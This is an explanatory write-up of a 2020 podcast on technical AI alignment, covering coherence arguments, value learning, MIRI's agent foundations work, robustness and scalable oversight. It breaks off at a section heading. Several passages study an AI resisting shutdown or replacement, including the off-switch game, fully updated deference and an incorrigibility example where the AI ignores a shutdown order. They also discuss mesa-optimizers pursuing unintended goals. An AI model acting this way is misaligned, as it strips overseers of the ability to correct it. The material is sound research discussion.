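# Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah on technical AI alignment: the Future of Life Institute podcast of April 2020

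## The episode, its speakers and the argument for AI risk they began with

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to. The field grew out of concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A small number of researchers thought that AI far more capable than humans could cause this if it pursued the wrong goals. By 2020 several groups were working on the problem, and they disagreed about how to approach it and why AI was dangerous.

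On April 15, 2020, the Future of Life Institute published *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, an episode of its AI Alignment Podcast lasting 2 hours and 21 minutes. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Lucas Perry hosted, and the guests were Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah. The episode followed up on a two-part overview of the field that Perry had recorded with Shah a year earlier.

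Perry took the order of topics from Shah's "AI Alignment 2018-19 Review", and the conversation kept to it. The review is a long survey for which Shah had some 500 articles to choose from and linked to more than 300. It starts with the basic case for AI risk and moves through agency and optimization, the learning of human values, robustness, and ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, with forecasting near the end. Perry later asked both guests for their own forecasts, including how likely each thought a catastrophe was. In the review, Shah had mostly tried to describe each article as its authors would, and had put his own opinions in italics. On the podcast both men said what they thought, and within ten minutes Shlegeris objected to how Shah had set up the first topic.

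Shlegeris was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley and one of the oldest organizations in the field. He later became chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on reducing the danger from AI systems whose goals may differ from their developers'. Shah was in the sixth year of a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and published the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research. He now heads the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI.

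### What they meant by alignment

Perry asked both guests to define alignment. Shah said that people use the word in different ways and that he usually meant intent alignment, meaning that an AI system is trying to do what its user wants, even if it makes mistakes. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date can be aligned in this sense, but one that does so to earn a commission from the airline is not.

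Shlegeris began instead with why he cared about alignment. He expected powerful AI to be very important one way or another, and one risk he saw was that people might not know how to apply it reliably to the tasks they value. He wanted systems that would pursue those tasks rather than something dangerous. But he was happy to focus on intent alignment, and he borrowed a blunt version of it from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. In this version, an AI system that kills everyone through incompetence is a problem for the people who work on capabilities, while alignment researchers are responsible for making sure the system was trying to cause good outcomes.

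This is a narrower target than "safe AI", as both men knew. It covers the case the traditional argument is about, in which a capable system works against its users. It leaves out accidents caused by systems that are trying to help, and misuse by people who intend harm.

Researchers pursued that target in two broad ways. Agent foundations is MIRI's research into the mathematical theory of agents, optimization and decision-making. A typical question is how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of, since the standard theory places the agent outside its environment. Prosaic alignment aims to align AI built with existing machine-learning methods, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. A typical question there is how to train a neural network to pick up the intended goal rather than another goal that happens to earn the same reward. The two approaches differ over how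 much theory has to come first. It is hard to be sure that training has produced a safe agent if nobody can say what an agent is, but a theory of ideal agents may not describe anything that people build.

The traditional argument for AI risk leans on theory of the first kind, and its central premise is supposed to follow from a theorem.

### The traditional argument

As Shah laid it out, the argument runs roughly like this.

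1. Powerful AI systems will be strong optimizers. Strong optimization tends to end in extreme outcomes that are hard to foresee, so tests on weaker systems and ordinary common sense are not enough.
2. Such a system will be an expected utility maximizer. That is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value according to a fixed utility function, where a utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number.
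3. Expected utility maximizers seek power and resist shutdown. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an agent that someone has switched off cannot reach its goal at all. The field calls these convergent instrumental subgoals, because agents with very different final goals converge on them.
4. So if the goal is not one that humans care about, humans and the AI system become adversaries, and the humans are up against something smarter than they are.

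Coherence arguments are the usual support for the claim about expected utility. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they like better. Starting with tea, they pay for juice, then coffee, then tea again, and end up with the same drink and three pennies fewer. A very intelligent agent would presumably not waste resources like this, or at least not in ways humans could spot. According to the argument, such an agent must look to us like an expected utility maximizer.

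John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous theorem in this area in the 1940s. It concerns an agent with preferences between gambles, where a gamble assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. Suppose the agent can compare any two gambles and its preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses a preference. Then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

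The theorem is correct, but its axioms don't specify what counts as an outcome. In a casino, the outcomes are sums of money, and the theorem rules out a good deal of silly behavior. An AI system acting in the real world, however, is in effect choosing between entire histories of the universe, and any behavior at all fits some utility function over those histories.

Shah's example was a robot that only twitches. There is a utility function for which each twitch was the best thing the robot could have done at that moment. If somebody then smashes the robot with a hammer, there is also a utility function for which that was the best moment to break. Shlegeris gave the more everyday example of walking home by an inefficient route every day, where an observer can't tell whether he is bad at navigating or just likes that path.

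Shah had given a general method for constructing such a utility function in a 2018 essay. For any policy, meaning a complete rule for what an agent does after each possible history *h*, the function *U*(*h*, *a*) is 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy scores 1, the maximum, at every step. (If an agent could prolong its existence by departing from the policy, the function must also assign 0 to every step after a departure.) Every possible agent therefore maximizes some utility function, so the fact that an AI system maximizes expected utility does not help predict what it will do.

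This also undercuts the last step of the argument, about wrong goals, which is often put as the claim that even a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. That is false of utility functions over whole histories. A function that assigns 1 instead of 0 to some history in which a person needlessly stubs a toe is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. The fear makes sense for a much smaller class of functions, those that describe what we would ordinarily call a goal.

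Shah thought it a strong assumption that real AI systems will have simple utility functions, about money or paperclips and not about exact sequences of twitches. The assumption needed its own justification, he thought, and the theorem does not provide one. The theorem would rule out more behavior if a system cared only about the state of the world at a given time and not about its whole history. But it does not show that an agent must care only about such snapshots, and people themselves care about things that no snapshot shows, such as whether someone kept a promise.

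Elliott Thornley later disputed the premise on different grounds in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems said to show that an agent is liable to pursue strategies worse than some available alternative unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist.

Both men had once believed the argument they were criticizing. Shlegeris said he had been wrong to accept the direct step from "rational" to "expected utility maximizer" to "power-seeking". Shah said he had written his essay mainly because he had spent "half a year under the delusion that this was a valid argument". Neither proposed abandoning the mathematics. When Perry asked what other formal models of agents with goals existed, Shah mentioned attempts to model agency on markets or on groups of agents, and both agreed that no alternative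 was used nearly as much as expected utility.

### What holds the worry up without the theorem

Shah and Shlegeris both thought the spirit of the old argument was right. Shah reconstructed what people had actually believed without relying on axioms. He argued that a system like Google Maps does one thing well but cannot apply what it knows to new tasks. Running a company or making policy takes a system that keeps learning about the world and finding new ways to act in it, and the only known way to build one is to give it goals. So people who want powerful AI will probably build AI that pursues goals, and the argument's steps about power and shutdown can follow from that.

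Shlegeris added that building only tools may not help, because a really good tool would probably end up with the structure of an agent inside. Training a large neural network means searching through a huge number of possible programs, and he thought this search was likely to find something "agent shaped" even if the developer did not plan to build an agent. Shah did not disagree, but the two meant different things by "tool AI". Shah meant a system whose possible actions are so limited that none of them is likely to do harm, which Shlegeris called a non-standard use of the term. Shah later had Perry insert a note saying that he would rather avoid the term, since people attach so many different properties to it.

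These reasons to expect goals rest on guesses about engineering and about what people will want to build. The most useful reply to Shah's essay, Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), accepts this and asks whether coherence still gives some reason to expect goals. Grace makes two objections. The first is that Shah argued about logical implication, when what matters is probability. Although no behavior is impossible for a coherent agent, some behaviors may be far more likely than others.

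Her second objection is that an agent may be incoherent even if an observer can explain all its behavior as coherent, because its actual preferences may conflict. Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it first got for $5. The assistant probably wants its owner to have both a gym and money but weighs the two differently from one moment to the next, though it could instead value that exact sequence of purchases. If its preferences do conflict, both the assistant and its makers have a reason to reform it. Grace expects hardly any such reforms to produce a robot devoted to its own twitches. She expects them to leave an agent wanting much the same things as before but wasting less effort on them, which makes it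 pursue its goals more forcefully.

She does not claim to know how strong this force is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still are not.

In the comments under Grace's essay, Shah replied that she had mistaken what he was objecting to. He objected to deriving "cares about something" from "superintelligent" by pure mathematics. He did not dispute that an agent which cares about something may be pushed toward caring about it more consistently. Grace then distinguished weak goals, as when outcomes have some influence on decisions, from strong goals, as when a system pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence could push a system from weak goals to strong ones, but something else has to supply the weak ones. Shah said this was basically right, and he approved her later account of the dispute, apparently AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments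 imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, was less satisfied and compared utility to the health points of a video game character. Health points are related to health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a doctor would learn nothing about livers by trying to design an artificial one with as many health points as possible. Ngo thought nobody could yet say what it means for a real agent, with its tangled concepts and drives, to be an expected utility maximizer. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a sound theory of health points would still greatly help a doctor decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought designing an AI system was more like designing the liver.

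So the unsettled step in the argument is from intelligence to having any goals at all. In 2021 Shah questioned whether GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could be said to care about anything. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on long tasks and reward them for completing the task, which favors systems that steer toward outcomes. This fills much of the gap, but it depends on what companies choose to build, and they could have chosen differently.

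### The quarrel over the early writing

At the start of the episode, Shah presented the argument from rationality theorems as the traditional case for AI risk. Shlegeris saw that Shah was about to argue against it, and objected that this would unfairly leave listeners thinking the early case for AI safety had been wrong. He thought that whether the early case was "quite flawed" was an incredibly important question, which people should argue about openly rather than settle by how they tell the story. His own impression was that the early arguments were, on the whole, pretty good.

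Shah answered that people's reasons for thinking AI risky were probably good, but "the things they wrote down were not very good". He gave two examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He thought *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is about how quickly an AI system could improve itself, was good, but the talk *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard and Where to Start* was misleading. In a comment on Grace's essay a year later, he explained that the talk gives the impression that principles of rationality alone lead to dangerous AI. He said Yudkowsky does assume a system programmed with "objects of concern", which introduces goals into the argument, but that listeners can easily miss this assumption.

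Shlegeris more or less agreed that the written arguments seemed flawed but that the people behind them had probably had reasonable beliefs. He gave himself as an example of the harm the arguments had done, saying that "random people like me" who were readingLessWrong in around 2012, when the web forum hosted much of the early discussion, had ended up with "a lot of really stupid beliefs about AI alignment". He did not think that was the fault of those who were thinking about the problem best.

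## Utility functions, human values and agent foundations

Perry asked whether a utility function is a good way to represent what people want from AI systems, which is a separate question from whether coherence theorems are a good guide to how those systems will behave. Shlegeris warned that he and Shah were about to disagree. He thought that trying to model human preferences as a utility function was "really dumb and bad" and would not help anyone do anything useful. Shah said he had been about to predict that they would agree, and he mostly agreed.

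Shlegeris and Shah both divided the problem into ambitious value learning and specification learning. Ambitious value learning means inferring everything humans value so that an AI can act on it at large scale. Specification learning means teaching an AI what is wanted in one particular task. Shah coined the second term for the episode because he disliked "narrow value learning", which he had used in his earlier essays. Shlegeris had given up on ambitious value learning, but he did not object to a system that learns someone's utility function over movies, or to similar methods for an AI receptionist.

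He had a rule of thumb for telling the two apart. By the time AI reaches human level, he guessed, people will be about as good at conveying their preferences to AI systems as to other people. He thought a music nerd who spent a week on his Spotify history could probably recommend bands he would like. He was much less hopeful that a philosopher who had talked to him for a week could answer hard questions about his preferences, especially if the philosopher was not human.

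Shah listed some of the hard questions. How much does it matter to create new happy people, compared with helping those who already exist? What should an agent do if some outcomes might have infinite value? Should a tiny chance of an enormous good outweigh every other consideration? How should anyone act while unsure which moral theory is right? He was pessimistic about any scheme that needed the answers before human-level AI arrived.

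### Why behavior does not reveal values

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer what people value from their behavior by finding a reward function that would explain it. Because people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, a learner has to infer both what a person wants and the process that turns those wants into choices, which researchers call the planner. Many combinations of reward function and planner fit the same behavior exactly.

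Suppose a woman chooses between three lunches, and *U* is how much she really values each.

| Lunch | *U* | −*U* |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 5 | −5 |
| Salad | 2 | −2 |
| Cake | −4 | 4 |

A perfect planner with utility function *U* picks the highest number in the first column and gets soup. A perfectly anti-rational planner always picks the option it values least. With utility function −*U*, it picks the lowest number in the second column, which is also soup. If the soup runs out, both choose salad, and they would choose the same lunch from any other menu. But an AI that settled on the second explanation and tried to help would bring her cake, the lunch she likes least.

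Shah gave this argument on the podcast without the numbers. The general result comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation, and found that this preference does not help here. Turning the sensible explanation into its anti-rational counterpart takes only two minus signs, so the programs are about equally long. Some absurd explanations are probably shorter than either. One is that the woman wants nothing and would eat soup regardless. Another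 is that she values doing exactly what she does, the same construction Shah had used for his twitching robot.

The explanation we would accept is long because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to describe such effects correctly. This part of the case is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. Shah noted in his review that nobody had proved simplicity could not work, and that assumptions drawn from human judgment help.

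On the podcast, Shah compared the obstacle to the is-ought problem in philosophy. Developers can train an AI on any number of facts about what people do, but it takes an extra assumption to get from those facts to a utility function, which is supposed to determine how to act in new situations. Perry asked whether looking inside the brain would help. Shah thought the same problem would remain, because someone would still have to assume that activity in one neuron is good and activity in another is bad.

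People guess what others want all the time, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions about each other that they did not get from observation. They hope that researchers can find a minimal set to build into AI. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah described related research he had done on learning people's biases from data instead of assuming them. One such bias is discounting the future more steeply than could plausibly be rational.

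A commenter on the transcript thought both men made too much of the is-ought problem. The commenter wrote that there is no "true utility function that humans actually have", and that treating people as having goals is just a useful way to predict them roughly, which an AI could do as well as we do. The commenter thought we should judge an AI's moral reasoning by the standards people already use to recognize good moral reasoning, such as whether it involves careful deliberation and leads to decent outcomes.

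Shah replied that he completely agreed and could not see what he or Shlegeris had said against it. He said the reader's proposal was itself an assumption that bridges the gap, and he had no objection to a reasonable one, since nobody can deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming something either. This was milder than what he had said on the podcast, where he agreed that building in assumptions would probably not work. He thought it plausible but unlikely (about 10%) that approximating humans as expected utility maximizers would turn out okay even though it is not literally true. The reader then decided that they had mostly misread the exchange, but still thought is-ought was an imperfect analogy.

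### Two ways around the problem

Shlegeris saw two alternatives to ambitious value learning. One was to convince everyone not to use AI for anything that requires understanding human values on a large scale. The other was to let AI systems learn human values implicitly. He argued that a very capable AI will have an excellent model of people in any case. Even one whose only goal was to make paperclips would need it to manipulate people into letting it build factories. Developers could therefore give a very capable AI a task that it does well only by using that model, such as answering questions the way humans would. This was the idea behind Christiano's iterated amplification, which aims to get the effect of a great deal of human thinking with few resources.

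Perry wondered why an AI that understood human values could not write them down as an explicit function. Shlegeris said the AI could do so itself, but we can't force that structure on it from outside. Shah compared this to image recognition, where researchers used to design features by hand and got much better results once they let neural networks find their own. Similarly, people don't teach children to catch a ball with Newton's equations. Shlegeris thought this explained why hand-built representations perform badly but missed the main point. His worry was about a model that predicts people very well. If you split such a model into a planner and a utility function, the utility function still might not be anything you would want an AI to maximize.

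His second alternative relies on a capable AI being very good at answering "is" questions about how people would answer "ought" questions. Shlegeris called this a good starting point but gave reasons why it would not be enough. If an AI had to choose between two designs for a city, the people it consulted might not be able to tell from the plans what living there would be like. Their answers might also depend on how the AI phrased the question, so searching for the plan that gets the most enthusiastic response could lead to a bad city.

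Chatbot developers have since taken roughly the second approach. Their models learn from enormous amounts of text how people judge things, and further training rewards the answers that raters prefer. Nobody has had to write down a utility function for humanity. The city problem remains, because raters can only reward what looks good to them.

Perry asked how much of the philosophy could wait for the "long reflection", an idea of the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. During this period humanity, once reasonably safe, would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Shlegeris strongly supported the idea but was not hopeful about achieving it. The hard questions could wait if the world used powerful AI only for tasks that did not require it to understand human values, but he was pretty pessimistic about that plan. If someone solved alignment completely, AI systems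 could do parts of the reflection as needed, but he doubted that this was technically feasible.

Shah was more optimistic. He argued that an AI that only did what humans do now would not obviously require solving any philosophical problems, and that people and AI systems could reflect together afterward. Shlegeris said this argument made no sense to him. Shah answered that he meant only that such a system is possible, not that anyone knew how to build it.

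### Would an uncertain AI let itself be replaced?

Shah offered one argument for ambitious value learning, though he did not find it very convincing. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction, because people's attempts to change it are evidence that something about it is not serving them well.

The formal version comes from Shah's research center. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The same reward function determines both players' scores, but only the human knows what it is, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Watching an expert is often a poor way to learn, because the most efficient way to do a task may not be a good way to teach it.

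In one of their examples, the human first makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, the human would make two staples. A robot that inferred from this that the human wanted only staples would make 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot learns that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

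*The Off-Switch Game*, a companion paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), makes the link to shutdown. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking is worth 6 on average, because a rational human will stop the plan whenever it is bad. The paper proves that with a rational human, asking is never worse than the other two options.

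The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot learns. Suppose it becomes 99% sure the plan is good, and the human makes the wrong call 5% of the time. Asking is now worth about 9.4 and acting at once 9.8, so the robot does better by bypassing the human. Sometimes we want this. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

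Shlegeris asked what happens when people want to replace the AI with one that infers their values differently. The first AI optimizes for human values as estimated by its own method. By that standard its replacement would get things wrong, so the first AI has a reason to resist, even if it is unsure which of four utility functions is correct.

Shah knew this argument as "the problem of fully updated deference" and thought it was a good one. The name refers to an AI that has learned all it can from people and no longer has a reason to defer to them. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so it may stop deferring before then. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as MIRI's reply to Shah's center, and gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color.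 Being unsure which color that is doesn't stop the AI from making paperclips.

Shah only partly agreed, finding it confusing to say that an AI ultimately values whatever its own learning procedure would conclude. That seemed to add an assumption, not in the model, about how the AI chooses its actions. Shlegeris said he was only reading the algorithm literally. Shah then agreed that an optimal player of the cooperative game, playing over a long period, is "definitely going to prefer to keep itself in charge", but he remained unsure about real systems.

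*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had already quantified a similar worry. In its game, a cautious action is worth 1. A bold action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign in the AI's reward function, and the AI does not consider this possible. With the error, it values the disastrous case at 54 instead of −50, so it takes the bold action and ignores an order to shut down. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases together can add. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can get an average of 0.9, but only as long as the AI cannot avoid situations where it would receive the order.

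An AI that is uncertain about human values may be right, by our own standards, to resist a worse replacement if the true values are among the possibilities it considers and it learns about them correctly. Shlegeris's objection therefore matters when the learning method is flawed. But that is exactly when people would want to replace the AI, and when its uncertainty helps them least.

Later work has added difficulties. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything relevant, and shows that the AI may then have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the cooperative game. Besides uncertainty, it calls for preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked and utilities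 for which some considerations outweigh any amount of others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an impossibility result for naive maximizers of expected reward, but also gives utility functions that guarantee the AI accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game.

Despite his pessimism, Shlegeris was glad that people worked on value learning. He thought much of the engineering would also be useful for modest tasks, and would be available if the ambitious version turned out to be possible. Shah liked that the formalism leads naturally to interaction between human and AI, since he expected any helpful system to need a lot of it.

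### Agent foundations and MIRI's bet

All of this assumes that developers can choose what an AI optimizes for, which may not be possible with machine learning. Training is a search through possible programs, as Shlegeris had pointed out earlier, and the program it selects may itself search for ways to reach a goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named such a program a mesa-optimizer in their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Its goal must produce good results in training, or it would not have been selected, but the same goal could lead to quite different results elsewhere. Shah said that in this picture developers have almost no control over what the system optimizes for. He did not think the technique was in much use yet. The closest example he knew was meta-learning, in which researchers train a system to learn new tasks.

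One solution would be to understand optimization well enough to write the optimizer directly. Its designers would then know its goal because they had put it there. This is hard, partly because nobody has a good definition of an optimizer. If an optimizer is anything that makes some quantity go up, then a bottle cap is one, because it increases the amount of water that stays in the bottle.

Embedded agency, another part of MIRI's research, deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe the difficulties this creates in their series *Embedded Agency*. In the standard theory, an agent assigns a probability to every way its environment could be. Shah said he can't have such beliefs about the entire Earth because it contains him.

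Perry asked Shlegeris to explain why this mattered, and Shlegeris replied, "I am a bad MIRI employee." He said he didn't really get that part of the agenda or see the path from it to a good alignment strategy. When Shah said that he, too, saw no good strategy that began with understanding optimization, Shlegeris objected. He could see how understanding optimization might be really nice, since it might remove the need for mesa-optimizers and the problem of their goals. But he had not thought much about the relevance of embedded agency and decision theory.

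He gave the case for embedded agency anyway, as he understood it. If you write an agent by hand, it is probably a bad idea to build in plainly false assumptions, such as that the agent stands outside the world. He also recalled that when he studied physics, he liked to find the easiest question he could not answer and work on it until he could, hoping this would help him with harder ones. Embedded agency might be that kind of question for superintelligence.

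They also disagreed about the odds of success. Shlegeris relayed MIRI's argument that small groups have sometimes solved problems like this one, and that formalizing the foundations of mathematics might have looked just as hopeless before anyone had done it. Shah answered that we hear about the successes, while many similar attempts may have failed without our hearing of them. In a note that Perry added after the recording, Shah said he did not expect anyone to understand optimization well enough, and soon enough, to build optimizers that could rival the AI systems people were already making.

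Eight months later, in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. Since 2017, mostly in private, MIRI had been looking for new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. Soares did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the project. MIRI gave it up partly because progress was too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive, which was close to Shah's objection. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about most other approaches to alignment.

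Shlegeris had been most ready to defend this part of the program. The mathematical work he had found puzzling continued, and MIRI named two pieces of it as its most interesting public research of the year. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

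MIRI has since moved away from research as its main activity. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He wrote that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on, to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a footnote in the 2024 update, both think humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment.

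## Aligning systems built by machine learning

Researchers working on prosaic alignment don't wait for a theory of optimization, but their methods still have to work in unfamiliar situations and on tasks that people can't check. Perry began this part of the conversation by asking what robustness is and why it matters.

### Robustness and inner alignment

Shah said that people use the word "robust" in different ways. To him, a robust agent is one that doesn't fail catastrophically in situations slightly different from those its designers had in mind. The standard example of such a failure is an adversarial example. For instance, someone alters a photo of a panda so slightly that no human can see the difference, and an image classifier then labels it a gibbon with 99% confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a recent paper at the time, attributes these failures to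 classifiers' use of real patterns in the pixels that people cannot see. The patterns help classifiers label new images correctly, but tiny changes to an image can disrupt them. Shah believed this explanation, though it was disputed.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning have similar weaknesses. Researchers at Shah's center took two simulated robots, a kicker and a goalkeeper, that had learned soccer by playing each other. They stopped training the kicker and trained a new goalkeeper against it. The new goalkeeper learned to fall down and flail on the ground, and the kicker then usually failed even to touch the ball.

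Shah was not sure how this related to existential risk. He thought a real adversary would probably not stick to invisible changes or have full access to the system's internals. He most wanted the system's "motivation" to be robust, so that it agrees with what humans want in any situation that will come up.

Shlegeris divided the topic into capability problems and inner alignment. He expected the rest of the world to solve the capability problems without help from alignment researchers. One example was safe exploration, where a system has to avoid doing anything terrible while it learns, and he guessed that fairly dumb techniques would be enough. Inner alignment means making the goal a trained system pursues match the goal it was trained on. He called this "half of the AI safety problem or more" and was not very optimistic that prosaic techniques could solve it.

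Shah mostly accepted the division, but he was more hopeful that solutions to ordinary robustness problems would also help with motivation. Shlegeris thought about it and agreed. He said image classifiers were probably the right place to start, even if making them robust would not be enough to align a mesa-optimizer. If nobody could do that in about ten years, he would be "super pessimistic" about the harder problem.

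### The prediction about image classifiers

Shah expected that bigger networks and more data would make adversarial examples of this kind mostly go away. Shlegeris thought that larger models, adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the model) and a couple of other clever ideas would produce classifiers robust to "epsilon ball" perturbations in 5 or 10 years at the latest. An epsilon ball is the set of all images that differ from the original by no more than a fixed small amount. The limit usually applies to each color value of each pixel.

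The five years ended in April 2025. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the results for the most robust model on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in a thousand. The attacks could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4 on ImageNet.

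| | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) reports a slightly lower figure for the same ImageNet model, 58.9%, and 0% under attack for an ordinary network, ResNet-50. So adversarial training helps a lot, but it lowers accuracy on normal images, and the ImageNet model still misclassifies more than a third of pictures under attack.

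An attack sometimes changes what a picture actually shows, so a perfect score is not a fair standard. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) put people's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at about 90%. The best classifier still scores about 15 points lower.

Shah's recipe of more data and bigger networks works, but slowly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on distortions that people can see, such as geometric masks and changes of artistic style. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13. Across training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images, their fitted line for data falls only from about 36% to 23%. Newer systems that combine vision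 and language are also vulnerable to invisible changes. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) used full access to one such model to make it report a different picture and deny the original in 38% of cases, with changes of at most 4 steps.

Shah's prediction has not come true so far, and Shlegeris's would come true only with a big jump by 2030. This may be partly because researchers lost interest. The newest model on the leaderboard that Bunzel used dates from 2024, and Shah's review had already called this kind of attack an unrealistic threat.

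It is also doubtful that success would have shown much about motivation. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. Two models that give opposite answers to a two-way question must average 50% between them, so the results from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images are more informative. Those models agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. A classifier can therefore be stable under small changes and still distinguish lions from golden retrievers differently than we do.

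### Three ways to supervise a more capable system

The next topic was how to train systems to do things that their supervisors can't. Training a system on human demonstrations does little to make it better than the demonstrators. A system trained on human ratings can outperform the raters, but only in ways they can recognize. Shah wanted AI that could eventually do things people can neither demonstrate nor evaluate, and he described three proposals for achieving this.

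Iterated amplification alternates between two steps. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has the current AI system answer those, and combines the results. This is slow but gives better answers than the system could give alone. In the distillation step, developers train a neural network to predict these answers directly. The network then becomes the AI system for the next round.

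Suppose the first system can do what a person does in an hour, and the person always splits a question into ten parts. After one round, the new system approximates 11 hours of work, ten from the assistants and one from the person. After two rounds it approximates 111 hours, and after five rounds, more than 111,000. Nobody has to do all that work, because each round builds on the previous one.

In debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a human judge picks the winner. Each gains exactly what the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If one claims that a city plan will shorten commutes, the other can dispute the traffic forecast, and then a single number in it, so that the judge has to check only that number. Proponents hope that lying is harder than pointing out a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

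In recursive reward modeling, developers first train systems that help people evaluate simple tasks, then use those systems to help evaluate harder ones. Eventually, people might be able to train an AI to design a city without fully understanding why its design is good. Shlegeris liked this less than amplification because humans had to work out how to divide up the evaluation. Shah answered that one could train an agent to do that too, which Shlegeris called a really good point.

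Unlike ambitious value learning, these methods have a definite target, which is roughly what a person would conclude after a very long time to think. Shlegeris said they were better ideas than he had expected anyone to find, though he was not very optimistic that any of them would work. He thought short descriptions of the methods left out one advantage, which is that developers can choose the humans. They could put people through a month-long course and keep only the best half.

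### The factored cognition hypothesis

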